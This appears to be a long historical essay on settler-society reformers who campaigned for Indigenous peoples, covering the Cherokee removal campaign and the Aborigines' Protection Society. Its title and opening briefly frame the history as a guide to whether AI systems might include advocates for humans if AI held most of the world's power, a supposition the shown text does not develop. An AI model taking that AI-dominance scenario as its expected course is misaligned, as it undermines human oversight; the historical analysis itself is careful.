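# Humanitarian reformers in settler societies as advocates for Indigenous peoples, and whether AI systems could contain advocates for humans

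## Who the reformers were and what they could do

Humanitarian reformers in settler societies were members of the colonizing population who organized to improve its treatment of Indigenous peoples. They worked in Britain, the United States and Australia from the late 1820s into the 1970s, in groups such as the Aborigines' Protection Society (London, 1837) and the Indian Rights Association (Philadelphia, 1882). Some slowed the taking of Indigenous land, and a few helped to reverse it. Others believed they were being kind when they designed policies that took land and children. The reformers' record also bears on how much it would help humans to have advocates among AI systems if those systems came to hold most of the power in the world.

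### Settlers and land

A settler society is one founded by colonists who came to stay and to take the land. Settlers in Australia or the American West wanted land for farms, pasture and mines, and Indigenous peoples were already living on it. In British India, by contrast, a small number of officials and soldiers ruled a very large population and needed its labor and taxes.

The historian Patrick Wolfe gave this conflict its best-known description in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006). Kauanui (2016) explains in *A Structure, Not an Event* that Wolfe's "elimination" covers forced removal and assimilation as well as killing, since these also end a people's existence as a separate people with a prior claim to the place. In an interview with The Pinky Show, Wolfe called assimilation a way of getting rid of Indigenous people by turning them into settlers. This would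 have baffled most of the reformers, who thought of assimilation as a rescue.

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) estimates the total loss of land in the contiguous United States by comparing tribes' historical lands with those they hold today. The combined area fell by 98.9%, or by 93.9% when overlapping territories are counted only once. About 42% of the tribes have no recognized land, and the rest hold on average 2.6% of their former area. The researchers had to map the historical territories county by county, which is coarse, so the general size of the loss is more reliable than the exact percentages.

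The people nearest to Indian land pressed hardest for it. When Congress considered a bill around 1880 to break up tribal holdings, party made little difference to how members voted. According to Teaching American History's *Americanizing the Indian*, representatives closer to Indian land were more likely to vote for the bill.

### Why a people might need friends on the other side

By the 1880s armed resistance in the United States was nearly over. Clinton Fisk, who chaired the reformers' main annual conference, put the number of Indians outside Alaska at about 250,000 in 1887, when the country had some 60 million people. By his count they were less than half a percent of the population, so they would have had few votes even with full voting rights, and most of them could not vote.

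Congress made all Native Americans born in the country citizens in 1924, but the Constitution left voting rules to the states, as the Library of Congress explains in *Native American Voting Rights*, and several states barred them from voting. According to the National Archives, two Navajo veterans of the Marine Corps, Jimmie King and Howard Nez, went to a school in Shiprock, New Mexico, in May 1946 to register to vote. Both had been Code Talkers, who sent battlefield messages in a code based on Navajo. New Mexico and Arizona lifted their bans only after court decisions in 1948, and Utah kept its ban until 1962, according to Brown's *Native American Disenfranchisement*.

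Voting rights were less uniform in Australia. According to the National Museum of Australia, Aboriginal men could vote in Victoria, New South Wales and South Australia before the colonies federated in 1901, but Queensland excluded them in 1885 and Western Australia in 1893, and the federal franchise law of 1902 excluded Aboriginal people who did not already have a vote. The Parliamentary Education Office's *Commonwealth Electoral Act 1962* dates their general right to vote in federal elections to 1962 and in Queensland state elections to 1965.

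Settlers, meanwhile, were gaining political power. Laidlaw's *Protecting the Empire's Humanity* describes how most of Britain's settler colonies became largely self-governing between 1830 and 1870, many with a wider franchise than Britain had. Settlers who wanted land could now vote for the governments that allocated it.

The courts were often closed too. In New South Wales a witness had to swear a Christian oath, so most Aboriginal people could not testify, even about a killing they had seen. Smandych's *Contemplating the Testimony of 'Others'* traces the rule's history. In 1805 the colony's judge-advocate wrote that people without a religious tie could not give legal evidence, and approved of settlers taking reprisals instead. In 1824 the attorney general, Saxe Bannister, complained to London that the rule led to a "very frequent denial of Justice". Bannister later helped to lead the Aborigines'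 Protection Society, which had made the issue its top priority by 1838. In 1843 Parliament allowed colonies to admit unsworn testimony. Scholars disagree about how much credit the society deserves. The historian Jane Samson gives it a great deal, while Smandych gives more to James Stephen, the senior official at the Colonial Office, who had earlier worked against slavery. Either way, Aboriginal people got the change in the law through Britons who could reach ministers. New South Wales then declined to use its new power. Towards Truth's *Giving evidence in court* records that one bill failed there by a single vote, and that witnesses could not replace the oath with a promise to tell the truth until 1876.

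### The reformers

The reformers were mostly middle-class, religious and urban. The Bodleian Libraries, which hold the surviving letters of the Aborigines' Protection Society, say that middle-class white philanthropists ran it from London. Among them were its two founders, Thomas Hodgkin, a Quaker physician with inherited money, and Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the fight in Parliament for the law that abolished slavery in most of the British Empire.

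Their equivalents in the United States called themselves the Friends of the Indian. Joy, in a commentary on the *Address of the Lake Mohonk Conference on Indian Affairs*, describes them as clergymen, politicians, officials and journalists, mainly from the cities of the Northeast. They met every year from 1883 to 1916 at Lake Mohonk, a resort in New York State owned by Albert Smiley, a Quaker. Fisk had been an abolitionist and had worked among freed slaves after the Civil War. Quakers were prominent in the movement, and the New England Yearly Meeting (2024), a regional Quaker body, now says they were central to the federal plan to "civilize and Christianize" Native people.

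The reformers' background in anti-slavery work shaped what they proposed. It gave them methods, such as public meetings and pamphlets, and an analogy. Speakers at Lake Mohonk described the reservation (the land set aside for a tribe) as bondage and individual landownership as emancipation. But many members of tribes wanted to keep them, unlike enslaved people, who wanted to leave slavery.

Australia's main national group, the Association for the Protection of Native Races, came later, beginning in Sydney in 1911. Reid (2026) compares it with the British and American societies in *Indigenous Rights, Philanthropy and Humanitarian Governance across the Anglo World, 1837–1951*. White members dominated all three, and their governing committees were full of politicians, clergymen and anthropologists.

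Most of these reformers lived far from the frontier, which shielded them from settlers' hostility but left them poorly informed. Reid cites Henry Reynolds's work on Australians who criticized their own society's conduct, most of them missionaries, whom Reynolds found to be lonely and widely hated. Letters to Hodgkin, a London doctor, went astray, news arrived late or garbled, and he often trusted the wrong informants, as Laidlaw (2023) recounts in *Uncovering Histories of Humanitarianism*.

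### What they could supply

Indigenous people had so few votes that reformers first sought support from other voters. The Aborigines' Protection Society decided early on that its chief obstacle was public apathy, because members of Parliament had no reason to act if voters did not care. The Indian Rights Association thought the problem was public ignorance, and set out to inform people so that they would press Congress. It also kept a full-time lobbyist in Washington. The Australian association tried to organize its members to sign petitions.

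Reformers also had money, or knew people who did. Donations paid for journals, travel and staff, and Hodgkin covered a good part of the London society's costs and hosted its meetings at home. Reformers could help with legal cases. In 1914 the society, by then merged with the Anti-Slavery Society, sent its secretary to Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) to collect sworn statements from Africans whose case it was supporting before the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the empire's highest court of appeal. Reformers could also give Indigenous people an audience in Britain. Nahnebahwequa, an Ojibwa woman from Canada, addressed the society's annual meeting in 1860, when few Britons would otherwise have heard an Indigenous speaker.

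The Indian Rights Association was particularly good at gathering information. Between 1882 and 1927 its representatives made at least 28 long journeys to reservations, by Reid's count, and officials came to rely on their findings. In the summer of 1887 Congress and the Indian Bureau, the federal office in charge of tribes, were pressing President Grover Cleveland to move the Cheyennes, Arapahoes, Wichitas, Kiowas and Comanches out of western Oklahoma and open the land to settlers. Cleveland and the secretary of the interior asked the association to investigate. Its investigators reported that the tribes were bitterly opposed and advised against the move, and Cleveland dropped it. The next president, Benjamin Harrison, reversed that decision.

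This was about as much access as any outside group could hope for, and it delayed a removal. But the same report to the president recommended, without the tribes having any say, that the government instead seek land from the Seminoles and Creeks, who the association thought were readier to sell.

### Four policies

Protection, in the nineteenth-century sense, meant placing Indigenous people under the guardianship of officials, often called protectors. In 1869 Victoria became the first Australian colony to adopt the full system, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission (2017). By 1911 the Northern Territory and every state except Tasmania had similar laws. The national inquiry report *Bringing Them Home* describes how, in some places, the Chief Protector replaced parents as the legal guardian of every Aboriginal child. A "protectorate" can be either a colonial department of protectors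 or a territory under a foreign power's protection, which is what the Aborigines' Protection Society wanted for Fiji in 1870.

Assimilation was the policy of making Indigenous people give up their institutions, language and customs for those of the settlers. The Lake Mohonk conference of 1884, for example, called for taking young Indians off the reservations to industrial schools in white communities, and placing them with white farmers and artisans to learn "the trades and home habits of their employers".

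Allotment divided land that a tribe held in common into plots owned by individuals. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, named after Senator Henry Dawes of Massachusetts, the head of a family could receive 160 acres, with full title after 25 years. If 300 families shared a reservation of 100,000 acres, their plots would total 48,000 acres (not counting the smaller plots for single people), and 52,000 acres would be left over. The government could buy this "surplus land" from the tribe and open it to settlers.

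Self-determination is the right of a people to govern its own affairs. In the United States, a tribe may now choose to run a federal Indian school itself with a government grant, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Tribal Self-Determination Authorities* (2024). The policy dates from a 1975 act. According to *Enrolled Bill S. 1017*, a White House memorandum from January of that year, the act's main effect was that federal departments would contract with tribes to run services that federal agencies had previously provided. This policy is narrower than the general right, since Congress still writes the law and could reduce what it allows.

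### How to judge a case

Nearly all of these groups meant well, so their intentions are a poor guide to their effects. Four questions are more useful:

1. What did the group ask for?
2. Did the people concerned want it?
3. What happened to their land, their lives and their self-government?
4. What would probably have happened without the group?

The second question needs asking because the reformers often skipped it. Joy writes that the Friends of the Indian never thought it necessary to find out what Indian people wanted. Laidlaw finds that the London society was too confident both that Indigenous peoples wanted its policies and that the policies would help them. A group could make either mistake without the other. For instance, many Native Americans had little interest in US citizenship, yet it gave them constitutional rights and access to the federal courts. The members of a people also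 didn't always agree, and their views could change. Many Indian parents wanted schooling for their children until they saw that the government's schools were meant to destroy tribal cultures.

The fourth question is the hardest, and the reformers gave conflicting answers to it. Speaking at Lake Mohonk a few months after the Dawes Act passed, Dawes told the conference that the law would never have existed without the conference. In the same speech he described the breakup of the reservations as the work of a power that nobody could resist. The first claim would make the reformers responsible for allotment, while the second implies that they could at most have changed its terms. Evidence of what officials were planning before a group stepped in, and of what they did once they stopped listening to it, can narrow the gap between these claims. In western Oklahoma, Congress was already pressing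 for removal and the next president gave way, so the Indian Rights Association probably won the tribes there little more than some time.

The seven cases, in order of date, are:

- the campaign against the removal of the Cherokee from the southeastern United States, 1829–1838
- the Aborigines' Protection Society in London, 1837–1909
- protection as government policy in Australia, 1838–1951
- the Indian boarding schools in the United States, from the 1870s
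- the Indian Rights Association and the division of tribal land, from 1882
- John Collier, who went from campaigning against allotment to running the Indian Bureau, and Collier's fellow reformers, 1922–1945
- the non-Native allies of Red Power, the Native American movement for treaty rights and self-determination, 1964–1978

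## The campaign against Cherokee removal, 1829–1838

In the late 1820s the Cherokee Nation still held about 5 million acres where Georgia, Alabama, Tennessee and North Carolina meet. Cotton planters wanted the land. In 1802 the federal government had promised Georgia that it would buy out the Indian title within the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms, but the Cherokees refused to sell any more land. They had farms, mills and schools, and they adopted a written constitution in 1827. Georgia's legislature responded by adding Cherokee land to the state's counties and declaring Cherokee law void there from June 1, 1830.

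Earlier presidents had pressed the eastern tribes to exchange their land for land in the West but had not forced them (Jenkins and Gray, *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act*, 2023). Andrew Jackson, who took office in March 1829, told the southern tribes to move beyond the Mississippi or live under state law, and asked Congress for the means to move them.

Cherokees and reformers campaigned together against this plan from the start. According to *Cultural Colonizers* (Gonzales, 2010), John Ross, the Principal Chief of the Cherokees, worked out a strategy with Jeremiah Evarts in the fall of 1828. Evarts was a lawyer who ran the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, a Boston organization with missions among the Cherokees. They agreed to fill the newspapers with articles against removal and to flood Congress with petitions. Few later reform societies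 consulted the people concerned so early.

### Evarts's argument from the treaties

Evarts wrote 24 essays for the National Intelligencer, a Washington newspaper, in the second half of 1829. He signed them "William Penn", after the Quaker founder of Pennsylvania, who had a reputation for dealing fairly with Indians. More than a hundred newspapers reprinted them, and one contemporary reckoned that over half a million people read them. The Cherokees' own newspaper carried them too. In the first essay, which survives as the Cherokee Phoenix's *Present Crisis in the Condition of the American Indians. No. 1*, Evarts complained that most Americans knew very little about the subject. He then set out to teach them the law, in roughly these steps:

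1. The Cherokees had always lived on the land and had never given up the part they still held. They needed no deed from anyone.
2. When a European king claimed land by discovery, the claim held only against other European powers. A colonial charter based on it gave Georgia no title against the people living there.
3. The United States had made treaties with the Cherokees as a nation since 1785. In the Treaty of Holston (1791) the Cherokees gave up some land, and the United States promised to "solemnly guarantee" the rest.
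4. The Constitution makes treaties the supreme law of the land, so these bound Georgia as well as the president.
5. Georgia had itself accepted in 1802 that the land should be obtained peaceably and on reasonable terms, which makes sense only if the owners can refuse.
6. Georgia therefore had no right to extend its laws over the Cherokees, and the president had a duty to protect them.

Georgia's best reply was based on its colonial boundaries. Evarts addressed this argument in the National Intelligencer. His *Present Crisis in the Condition of the American Indians No. XVII* covers the states' dispute after the Revolution over who should have the unsettled western lands. Jackson argued instead that the whole treaty system was farcical, an awkward position because he had negotiated five treaties with the southern tribes himself between 1816 and 1820.

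The argument did not depend on the Cherokees being farmers or Christians, which made it stronger than many of the campaign's other arguments.

### The petitions and the Senate speech

Evarts also asked Catharine Beecher, who ran a girls' school in Hartford, Connecticut, to rouse the country's women. Beecher's *Circular*, dated December 1829, urged "benevolent ladies" to petition Congress and to pass the letter on to their friends. Beecher kept her authorship secret and had the copies mailed from four other cities on the same day. Within two years, nearly 1,500 women from seven northern states had signed petitions, including 670 who signed a single petition in Pittsburgh. American women had never before organized to petition on a national political question, and Senator Thomas Hart Benton of Missouri mocked them at length for doing so.

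Cherokee women had organized against removal earlier, as *Circular Reasoning* (2009) points out. In 1817 and 1818 they petitioned the Cherokee National Council, speaking as the men's mothers and telling them to keep the land. Beecher's circular, by contrast, called the Indians a "helpless race".

Gonzales counts more than 1,400 petitions and memorials from Native and white opponents combined, though the two groups had different long-term aims. The missionaries feared that removal would interrupt their efforts to convert the Cherokees, whom they expected to merge eventually into American society. Most Cherokee leaders thought their people could adopt schools, farming and Christianity and remain a separate nation. This disagreement mattered little in 1830, when both groups wanted the Cherokees to stay where they were.

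In the Senate, Theodore Frelinghuysen of New Jersey spoke against the bill for six hours over three days in April 1830. He asked whether the obligations of justice changed with the color of a person's skin, and defended the tribes' right to keep their homes and have their treaties honored. He also praised the Cherokees for having "civilized" themselves. This praise probably won over some listeners, but it implied that a people less like white Americans would have had a weaker claim. The Senate then rejected three amendments by Frelinghuysen and one by Peleg Sprague of Maine that would have given the tribes more protection before and during removal.

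### The humanitarian case for removal

Supporters of removal also claimed to be acting out of kindness, some sincerely. Isaac McCoy, a Baptist missionary who had worked among tribes near the Great Lakes, had seen the harm that whiskey sellers and settlers did to Indian communities. He concluded that missions could succeed only at a distance from whites, and proposed a permanent Indian territory in the West. In the House, Wilson Lumpkin of Georgia argued that the southern tribes would die out if they stayed, and called the religious groups behind the petitions fanatics. Jackson appealed to "true philanthropy" in a speech quoted in Teach US History's *Andrew Jackson and Indian Removal*, but he also spoke of the wealth and population that the southern states would gain.

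According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indian Removal Act*, many southerners thought their northern critics were hypocrites because northerners had already overrun the tribes in their own region. The charge was fair, but it did not help the Cherokees.

McCoy, whom the government had employed as a surveyor of Indian land since 1828, had few followers among the clergy. In 1830 the Baptist mission board refused to endorse his petition in favor of removal. The head of the federal Indian Office set up a board to win religious support for removal, but it soon collapsed.

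McCoy was right that white Americans endangered the southern tribes, and Representative Storrs, a leading opponent of the bill, agreed. But much of the danger came from Georgia's laws, and the federal government, which offered to protect the Cherokees in the West, was declining to protect them where they were. There was also little reason to think that settlers would stop at the Mississippi. An Indian quoted in the Savannah Mercury, who had listened to many talks from Jackson, said they always ended with "get a little further; you are too near me."

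The Removal Act allowed the president to promise that the United States would "forever secure and guaranty" the tribes' new land in the west. The government moved the Creeks and Seminoles there under this promise, and in 1887 the Indian Rights Association suggested asking them for land again.

### A margin of five votes

The Senate passed the bill on April 24, 1830, by 28 to 19. All 24 members of Jackson's party who voted supported it, as did four of his opponents. The House passed it on May 26 by only 102 to 97. Southern members voted heavily in favor, and those from the rest of the country voted about two to one against.

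Party mattered a great deal in the House too. Jenkins and Gray find that a member's party alone correctly predicts 86% of the votes, compared with 72% for whether his state allowed slavery. But Jackson's party held about 136 of the 213 seats, so at least 20 of its members must have voted against the president's main bill of the session.

The removal bill came closer to failing than the final vote suggests. On May 24 Joseph Hemphill of Pennsylvania, a member of Jackson's party, proposed sending three commissioners from states with no interest in the land to ask the tribes whether they wanted to move. This would have delayed removal by up to a year. A motion to set his proposal aside tied at 98 to 98, and the Speaker, Andrew Stevenson, broke the tie in the administration's favor. He broke two more ties before the bill passed. The Cherokee Phoenix reported that David Crockett, the frontiersman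 from Jackson's state of Tennessee, told the House he would vote against the bill.

The evidence that the petitions changed votes is weaker than the narrow margin suggests. Members who presented more petitions against removal were more likely to vote no, but in Jenkins and Gray's analysis the connection disappears once they take party and slavery into account. Most of the petitions came from northern districts, where many members would have opposed the bill anyway. But three members changing sides would have defeated it, and a statistical model of 181 votes could easily miss an effect that small. Northern members of Jackson's party were certainly wavering under pressure from constituents, and party leaders made the vote a test of loyalty.

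In districts where Jackson was less popular, House members who had stood by him and voted for removal lost a good deal of support at the next election. Jenkins and Gray compared 185 House votes from before election day in 1830, and the four that best explained changes in members' support were all about removal. So the campaign, or the issue it had publicized, reached voters, but too late to change the law.

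Even a victory in May 1830 might not have saved the Cherokees. The Act only gave the president $500,000 and the authority to exchange land with tribes that chose to go. Georgia's takeover was due to begin within days in any case, and Jackson did not intend to stop it. The historian Claudio Saunt has suggested that if removal had been delayed a few years, it could have been held off until the economic crisis of 1837, and then until the Civil War. Jenkins and Gray think this very unlikely because it would have required several improbable events in a row.

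The opposition in Washington also faded quickly. In 1832 the Senate ratified the Creeks' removal treaty 43 to 0. Frelinghuysen had proposed that the senators first check whether the Creeks who negotiated it had their tribe's authority. His proposal lost 9 to 33, and he then abstained from the vote on the treaty.

### The allies give way

Georgia next moved against the missionaries. It required white men living on Cherokee land to obtain a license and swear allegiance to the state's laws, and in September 1831 a jury convicted eleven who had refused. The sentence was four years' hard labor. Nine avoided prison, but Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler, both of the American Board, went to the state penitentiary so that they could appeal. They won in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), in which the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in the Cherokee Nation. But the two men remained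 in prison after the ruling.

Evarts had died in May 1831. Jackson won re-election in November 1832, and South Carolina was threatening to defy a federal tariff, so politicians who had sympathized with the missionaries now wanted to calm Georgia down. At the end of December the American Board's governing committee advised Worcester and Butler to drop their case, and advised the Cherokees to make a treaty and move. The two men gave in, and Lumpkin, by then governor of Georgia, released them in January 1833.

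The board had some reason for this, since it no longer expected anyone to protect the Cherokees in Georgia, and they might get better terms by settling early. But its reasoning was close to McCoy's argument, which it had opposed for years, and the Cherokee government did not want to settle. Giving way meant that the board would have to move its missions west, but the Cherokees would lose their country.

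### What the Cherokees did

Ross and most Cherokees continued to refuse removal. Perdue (1989) describes in *Cherokee Women and Trail of Tears* how Cherokee leaders had hired lawyers and taken Georgia to the Supreme Court while the Choctaws and others signed treaties. In 1834 they turned down $3 million for most of their land. Georgia had meanwhile surveyed the Cherokee land within its borders and distributed it to its citizens by lottery.

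A minority of Cherokees came to think that resistance was hopeless, including Major Ridge, a prominent leader, his son John, and Elias Boudinot, the first editor of the Cherokee Phoenix. In early 1832 Boudinot was lecturing in the North against removal and believed that the ruling in the missionaries' case had opened a new era, but by the end of that year he favored negotiating. These men had reached the same conclusion as the American Board, but they and their families would bear the consequences.

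The Cherokee council rejected a treaty negotiated with the Ridges' faction in October 1835. Jackson's commissioner called another meeting for December at New Echota, the Cherokee capital. Ross urged people to stay away, and only 300 to 500 came. They signed a treaty that gave up all the eastern land for $5 million and territory in the West, and allowed the nation two years to leave.

The Senate ratified the Treaty of New Echota in May 1836 by 31 to 15. A treaty needs two-thirds, so one senator changing sides would have blocked it, and seven of Jackson's opponents had voted in favor. The vote was a better chance to stop removal than the House vote of 1830, because rejecting the treaty would have taken away the legal basis for deporting the Cherokees. Ross collected protests with some 15,000 names, most of the nation, but neither the Senate nor the president reopened the question. Unknown Cherokees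 killed the Ridges and Boudinot in June 1839.

### The removal of 1838 and what followed

In May 1838 soldiers began taking Cherokee families from their homes in Georgia, house by house, with almost none of their belongings. According to Jenkins and Gray, nearly 3,000 people left first, by river, and 500 to 700 of them died. The army then held about 16,000 in camps in Tennessee, where disease killed some 2,000 before the journey resumed in October. The remaining 14,000 or so traveled overland, managing the journey themselves, and reached what is now Oklahoma between January and March 1839.

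Nobody kept a full count of the dead. Perdue gives at least 4,000 out of 15,000, close to an estimate by Butler, the former prisoner, a doctor who travelled with one of the parties. Jenkins and Gray put it at about 5,000 out of a starting population of 21,000. In 1984 the demographer Russell Thornton compared population totals from before and after removal and argued that about 8,000 deaths was plausible. His method also counts people who died soon after arriving, but it depends on rough censuses.

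The campaign may have delayed the Cherokees' removal. The Digital Inquiry Group, which publishes history lessons, credits it with extending their stay. Many Choctaws had left by 1833 and most by the end of the 1830s, while most Cherokees stayed until 1838. But much of that difference came from the Cherokees' own refusal to sign a removal treaty.

The campaign helped the antislavery movement more than it helped the Cherokees. Many white opponents of slavery in the 1820s had favored sending freed slaves to Africa. Fighting removal led some of them to notice that this plan also relied on getting people's "consent" by making their lives unbearable. Several founders of the American Anti-Slavery Society (1833) had campaigned against removal, and the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison's newspaper masthead showed "Indian treaties" trampled beneath a slave auction. The Cherokees were an awkward fit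 for the antislavery cause because some of their leaders owned slaves.

In 1838 women sent Congress a second wave of petitions for the Cherokees, which *A Most Sacred Duty* connects to the growing antislavery movement. Beecher had turned against such petitioning by then, and wrote in 1837 that petitioning Congress fell entirely outside a woman's duty.

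## The Aborigines' Protection Society in London, 1837–1909

The Cherokees' allies needed the federal government to restrain Georgia, and it refused. British reformers in the same decade had more reason to hope that their government would restrain its colonies. The Crown appointed the colonial governors, and in 1833 Parliament had voted to abolish slavery over the protests of West Indian planters. In July 1834 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the campaign for abolition, persuaded the House of Commons to ask the king for measures to protect the native inhabitants of British settlements. He then chaired a select committee that took evidence from 1835 to 1837.

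### The Select Committee on Aborigines

The committee heard 46 witnesses, mostly missionaries, army officers and officials. Only a few were Indigenous, including Jan Tzatzoe, a Xhosa chief from the eastern frontier of the Cape Colony, and Andries Stoffel, a Khoikhoi man from the same colony.

Its final report went through the empire region by region. The committee wrote that the British had exterminated the native people of Newfoundland. At the Cape, the Khoikhoi population had fallen from at least 200,000 to about 32,000 since the Dutch arrived, though the earlier figure must have been a guess. John Philip, a missionary, described riding about 20 miles along the Xhosa frontier in November 1834 without finding one hut that soldiers had left standing. War broke out there the next month. British forces killed about 4,000 Xhosa fighters and took about 60,000 cattle, and the war cost Britain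 almost £242,000. The committee blamed the system more than the colonists. It stressed the expense of the war and argued that fair dealing would be cheaper.

Settlers wanted Indigenous land and dominated the colonial legislatures, which therefore had a conflict of interest when ruling on it. The committee responded by making protection a duty of the "executive government", in a passage quoted in Furphy's *Philanthropy or Patronage*. In practice this meant governors who answered to London. Colonial laws affecting Indigenous people would need royal approval, and governors would need London's permission before acquiring new territory. Labor contracts with Indigenous people could last no more than a year, and British subjects could not buy Indigenous land privately. For Australia the committee also proposed official protectors.

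The committee held that native inhabitants had an "incontrovertible right to their own soil". It noted that in 1834 Parliament had nonetheless described South Australia as "waste and unoccupied" and put it up for sale. The committee asked that some of the proceeds pay for missionaries and schools, but it did not ask Parliament to give the land back or to stop emigration.

The British government could act on such views when it wanted to. While the committee was still sitting, the colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, ordered the Cape's governor to return a large territory that the governor had just taken from the Xhosa. The settlers were furious, but they had no elected assembly that could refuse the order. It held for about eleven years, until another governor, Harry Smith, annexed the land again in 1847.

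### Hodgkin's society

Buxton and Thomas Hodgkin founded the Aborigines' Protection Society in 1837 to keep campaigning for Indigenous peoples. Membership cost a guinea a year. Buxton lost his seat in Parliament in 1837 and listed his parliamentary campaigns. He marked slavery as unfinished but ticked off "Aborigines", which Laidlaw calls optimistic. He soon fell out with Hodgkin and turned his attention to West Africa. Hodgkin ran the society until he died in 1866.

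One of the society's first acts was to republish the committee's report with evidence that the official version had left out. Edmonds and Laidlaw trace some of the copies in *The curious colonial afterlife of the 1837 Select Committee Report on Aborigines*. In August 1838 James Backhouse, a Quaker who had toured the Australian colonies, mailed the society's edition from Cape Town to at least 25 men and one woman in those colonies. Three of the men helped to found a branch in Sydney that October. Two others had been closely involved in the capture and execution of Aboriginal leaders in Western Australia. Many of the recipients, including Quakers and clergymen, went on to take up large amounts of Aboriginal land. Backhouse believed that merely knowing such a society existed would restrain the colonists, but the later conduct of these recipients is poor evidence for that.

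Hodgkin usually began by writing to missionaries, officials, travelers and Indigenous leaders to ask for details of particular injuries. His correspondents included Peter Jones (Kahkewaquonaby), an Ojibwa chief and missionary in Canada, and Moshoeshoe, who ruled the BaSotho in southern Africa. The society then turned the replies into pamphlets, addresses to the Colonial Office and, from 1847, articles for a journal usually known as the *Aborigines' Friend*. If enough readers complained to their members of Parliament, ministers might instruct a governor to act.

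The journal had trouble attracting readers. It ran long addresses to ministers and dense reports on tribal customs, and in 1848 Hodgkin promised fewer articles of "a somniferous quality". Frederick Chesson, who became assistant secretary in 1855 and later succeeded Hodgkin, had a better sense of publicity and sent more than 120 letters to newspapers. Reid finds that four of the seven main articles in the February 1875 issue dealt with kidnapping or human trafficking, subjects likely to interest readers who had grown up with the campaign against slavery.

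Hodgkin also quarreled with the missionary societies, the allies he most needed because they could draw audiences of thousands. The select committee had agreed with them that Christianity must come before any other kind of "civilization", or at least along with it. Hodgkin thought civilization should come first, and he accused missionaries of caring more for souls than for lives. Both sides expected Indigenous peoples to give up their own laws and customs eventually. The Aborigines' Protection Society's motto declared all peoples to be of one blood, and its leaders took this to mean that anyone could learn to live like the British.

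Laidlaw finds that civil servants met the society's letters with exasperation and derision, and she concludes that in Hodgkin's time the society failed to change colonial policy or practice. The 1843 law on unsworn testimony may be an exception, if one accepts the more generous account of the society's part in it. Laidlaw also notes that settlers and Indigenous people both thought the society more powerful than it was. This belief may have helped it attract correspondents.

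### Who paid, and why

Historians have usually described the mid-nineteenth century as a bad time for the society's cause, when its support withered. The uprisings in India in 1857 and at Morant Bay in Jamaica in 1865 hardened British attitudes to race. Critics mocked "telescopic philanthropy", meaning concern for distant peoples at the expense of the poor at home.

In a 2024 study, Reid tested this view by counting subscribers. He entered the names and sums from the society's surviving annual reports for 1840–73 into a database and adjusted the sums for inflation. He found 1,140 subscribers, who made 4,138 donations worth £5,255 in 1850 prices. Few stayed long, with 628 subscribing for only one or two years and 89 for ten or more.

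Income did not fall steadily. It rose in three waves, each of them around a colonial war:

| Years | What rose | Wars and uprisings |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–56 | Income, while membership fell | Eighth Xhosa War, 1850–53 |
| 1859–61 | Income and membership | First Taranaki War in New Zealand, 1860–61, soon after the Indian uprising |
| 1864–66 | Income and membership | Second Taranaki War, 1863–66, and Morant Bay, 1865 |

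So the events that were supposed to have ended support for the society brought it new subscribers, but also enemies. Of 53 newspaper articles that took a clear position on the society, 37 were hostile, nearly all of them in Conservative papers. Reid could establish the politics of only 24 members, 20 of whom were Liberals. He concludes that opinion split along party lines and that humanitarian feeling did not simply decline.

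The counts are good evidence against a steady collapse, but weaker evidence of growth. Income in 1865 was 93% higher than in 1840, but the British economy had grown by 75%, so relative to the economy the society's income had risen only about a tenth. 1865 also fell in the middle of a wartime surge, and its length is unknown because the lists for most of the years after 1866 are missing. The society employed a traveling lecturer, Samuel Abington, in the early 1860s, which must explain part of the second wave. The 1,140 people counted over a third of a century were a tiny following in a country of more than 20 million.

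Reid also attributes only 8% of the money, £419 in all, to the 89 long-term members. That is less than ten shillings each per year, under half the standard subscription, so either many of them paid reduced rates or Reid's figure is too low.

Reid read 62 speeches from the society's annual meetings to find out what attracted the others. He left out missionaries, the society's organizers and anyone who had subscribed for more than ten years, to focus on people who came and went. The most common theme, in 18 speeches, was that fair treatment of Indigenous peoples would prevent wars and so protect the speakers' friends and relatives in the colonies. Charles Hadfield, an army officer whose brother was an archdeacon in New Zealand, thought that honest dealing with the Māori would have avoided the first Taranaki war. One supporter proposed in 1850 that the society present itself as a friend of emigrants,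 since every parish in the kingdom had families with connections overseas.

Another ten speeches focused on colonization's effect on British morals. Speakers also worried about Britain's reputation abroad. James Bell complained in 1854 that Britain had no right to condemn Russia's conquests when its own were ten times larger.

Speakers often appeal to their audience's interests, whatever their own reasons, so the speeches may make the members sound more selfish than they were. Members had read in the journal for years that colonial injustice led to war, and Reid is unsure whether the journal created this belief or appealed to one they already held. Still, the timing of the donations also suggests self-interest, because the money arrived once fighting had begun, when it was late to prevent anything. Most of these subscribers would have had little reason to give money for a people whom settlers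 could push aside without an expensive war.

### New Zealand, 1831–1866

Humanitarians influenced British policy in New Zealand, but the Aborigines' Protection Society had little to do with it. The Church Missionary Society, an Anglican body, already had missions in the north. According to NZHistory, in 1831 it helped 13 Māori chiefs petition William IV for protection from lawless Europeans and from takeover by another foreign power. It then lobbied its contacts in government. James Stephen, who sat on its committee, became under-secretary at the Colonial Office in 1836.

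When ministers sent William Hobson to acquire New Zealand in 1839, they explained in his instructions that they had held back until then out of respect for the advice of Buxton's committee. The Treaty of Waitangi, which Hobson and a group of Māori chiefs signed in February 1840, confirmed the Māori in possession of their land and allowed them to sell it only to the Crown, which was close to the committee's proposal to ban private purchases. *God's Own Silence* gives Stephen, himself an evangelical, more credit for the treaty than it gives anyone else in the Colonial Office. *Colonization and humanitarianism* points out that historians tend to picture humanitarians as a lobby outside the government, although some of them were running it.

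The society was on friendly terms with the colonizers. Edward Gibbon Wakefield, whose New Zealand Company was already sending out settlers, discussed his plans with Hodgkin. He told a parliamentary committee in 1840 that the Māori might survive if the British created "a Native gentry" among them. Promoters of colonization had also joined the society's committee to win support for their schemes. One was George Fife Angas, who helped found the South Australian Company and was on the committee from the start.

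The Treaty of Waitangi protected the Māori only as far as governors chose to apply it. Te Ara records that the colony's official protector, George Clarke, lost his post in 1846 after George Grey became governor. In his last message to Grey, Clarke wrote that the Māori regarded the treaty as their Magna Charta.

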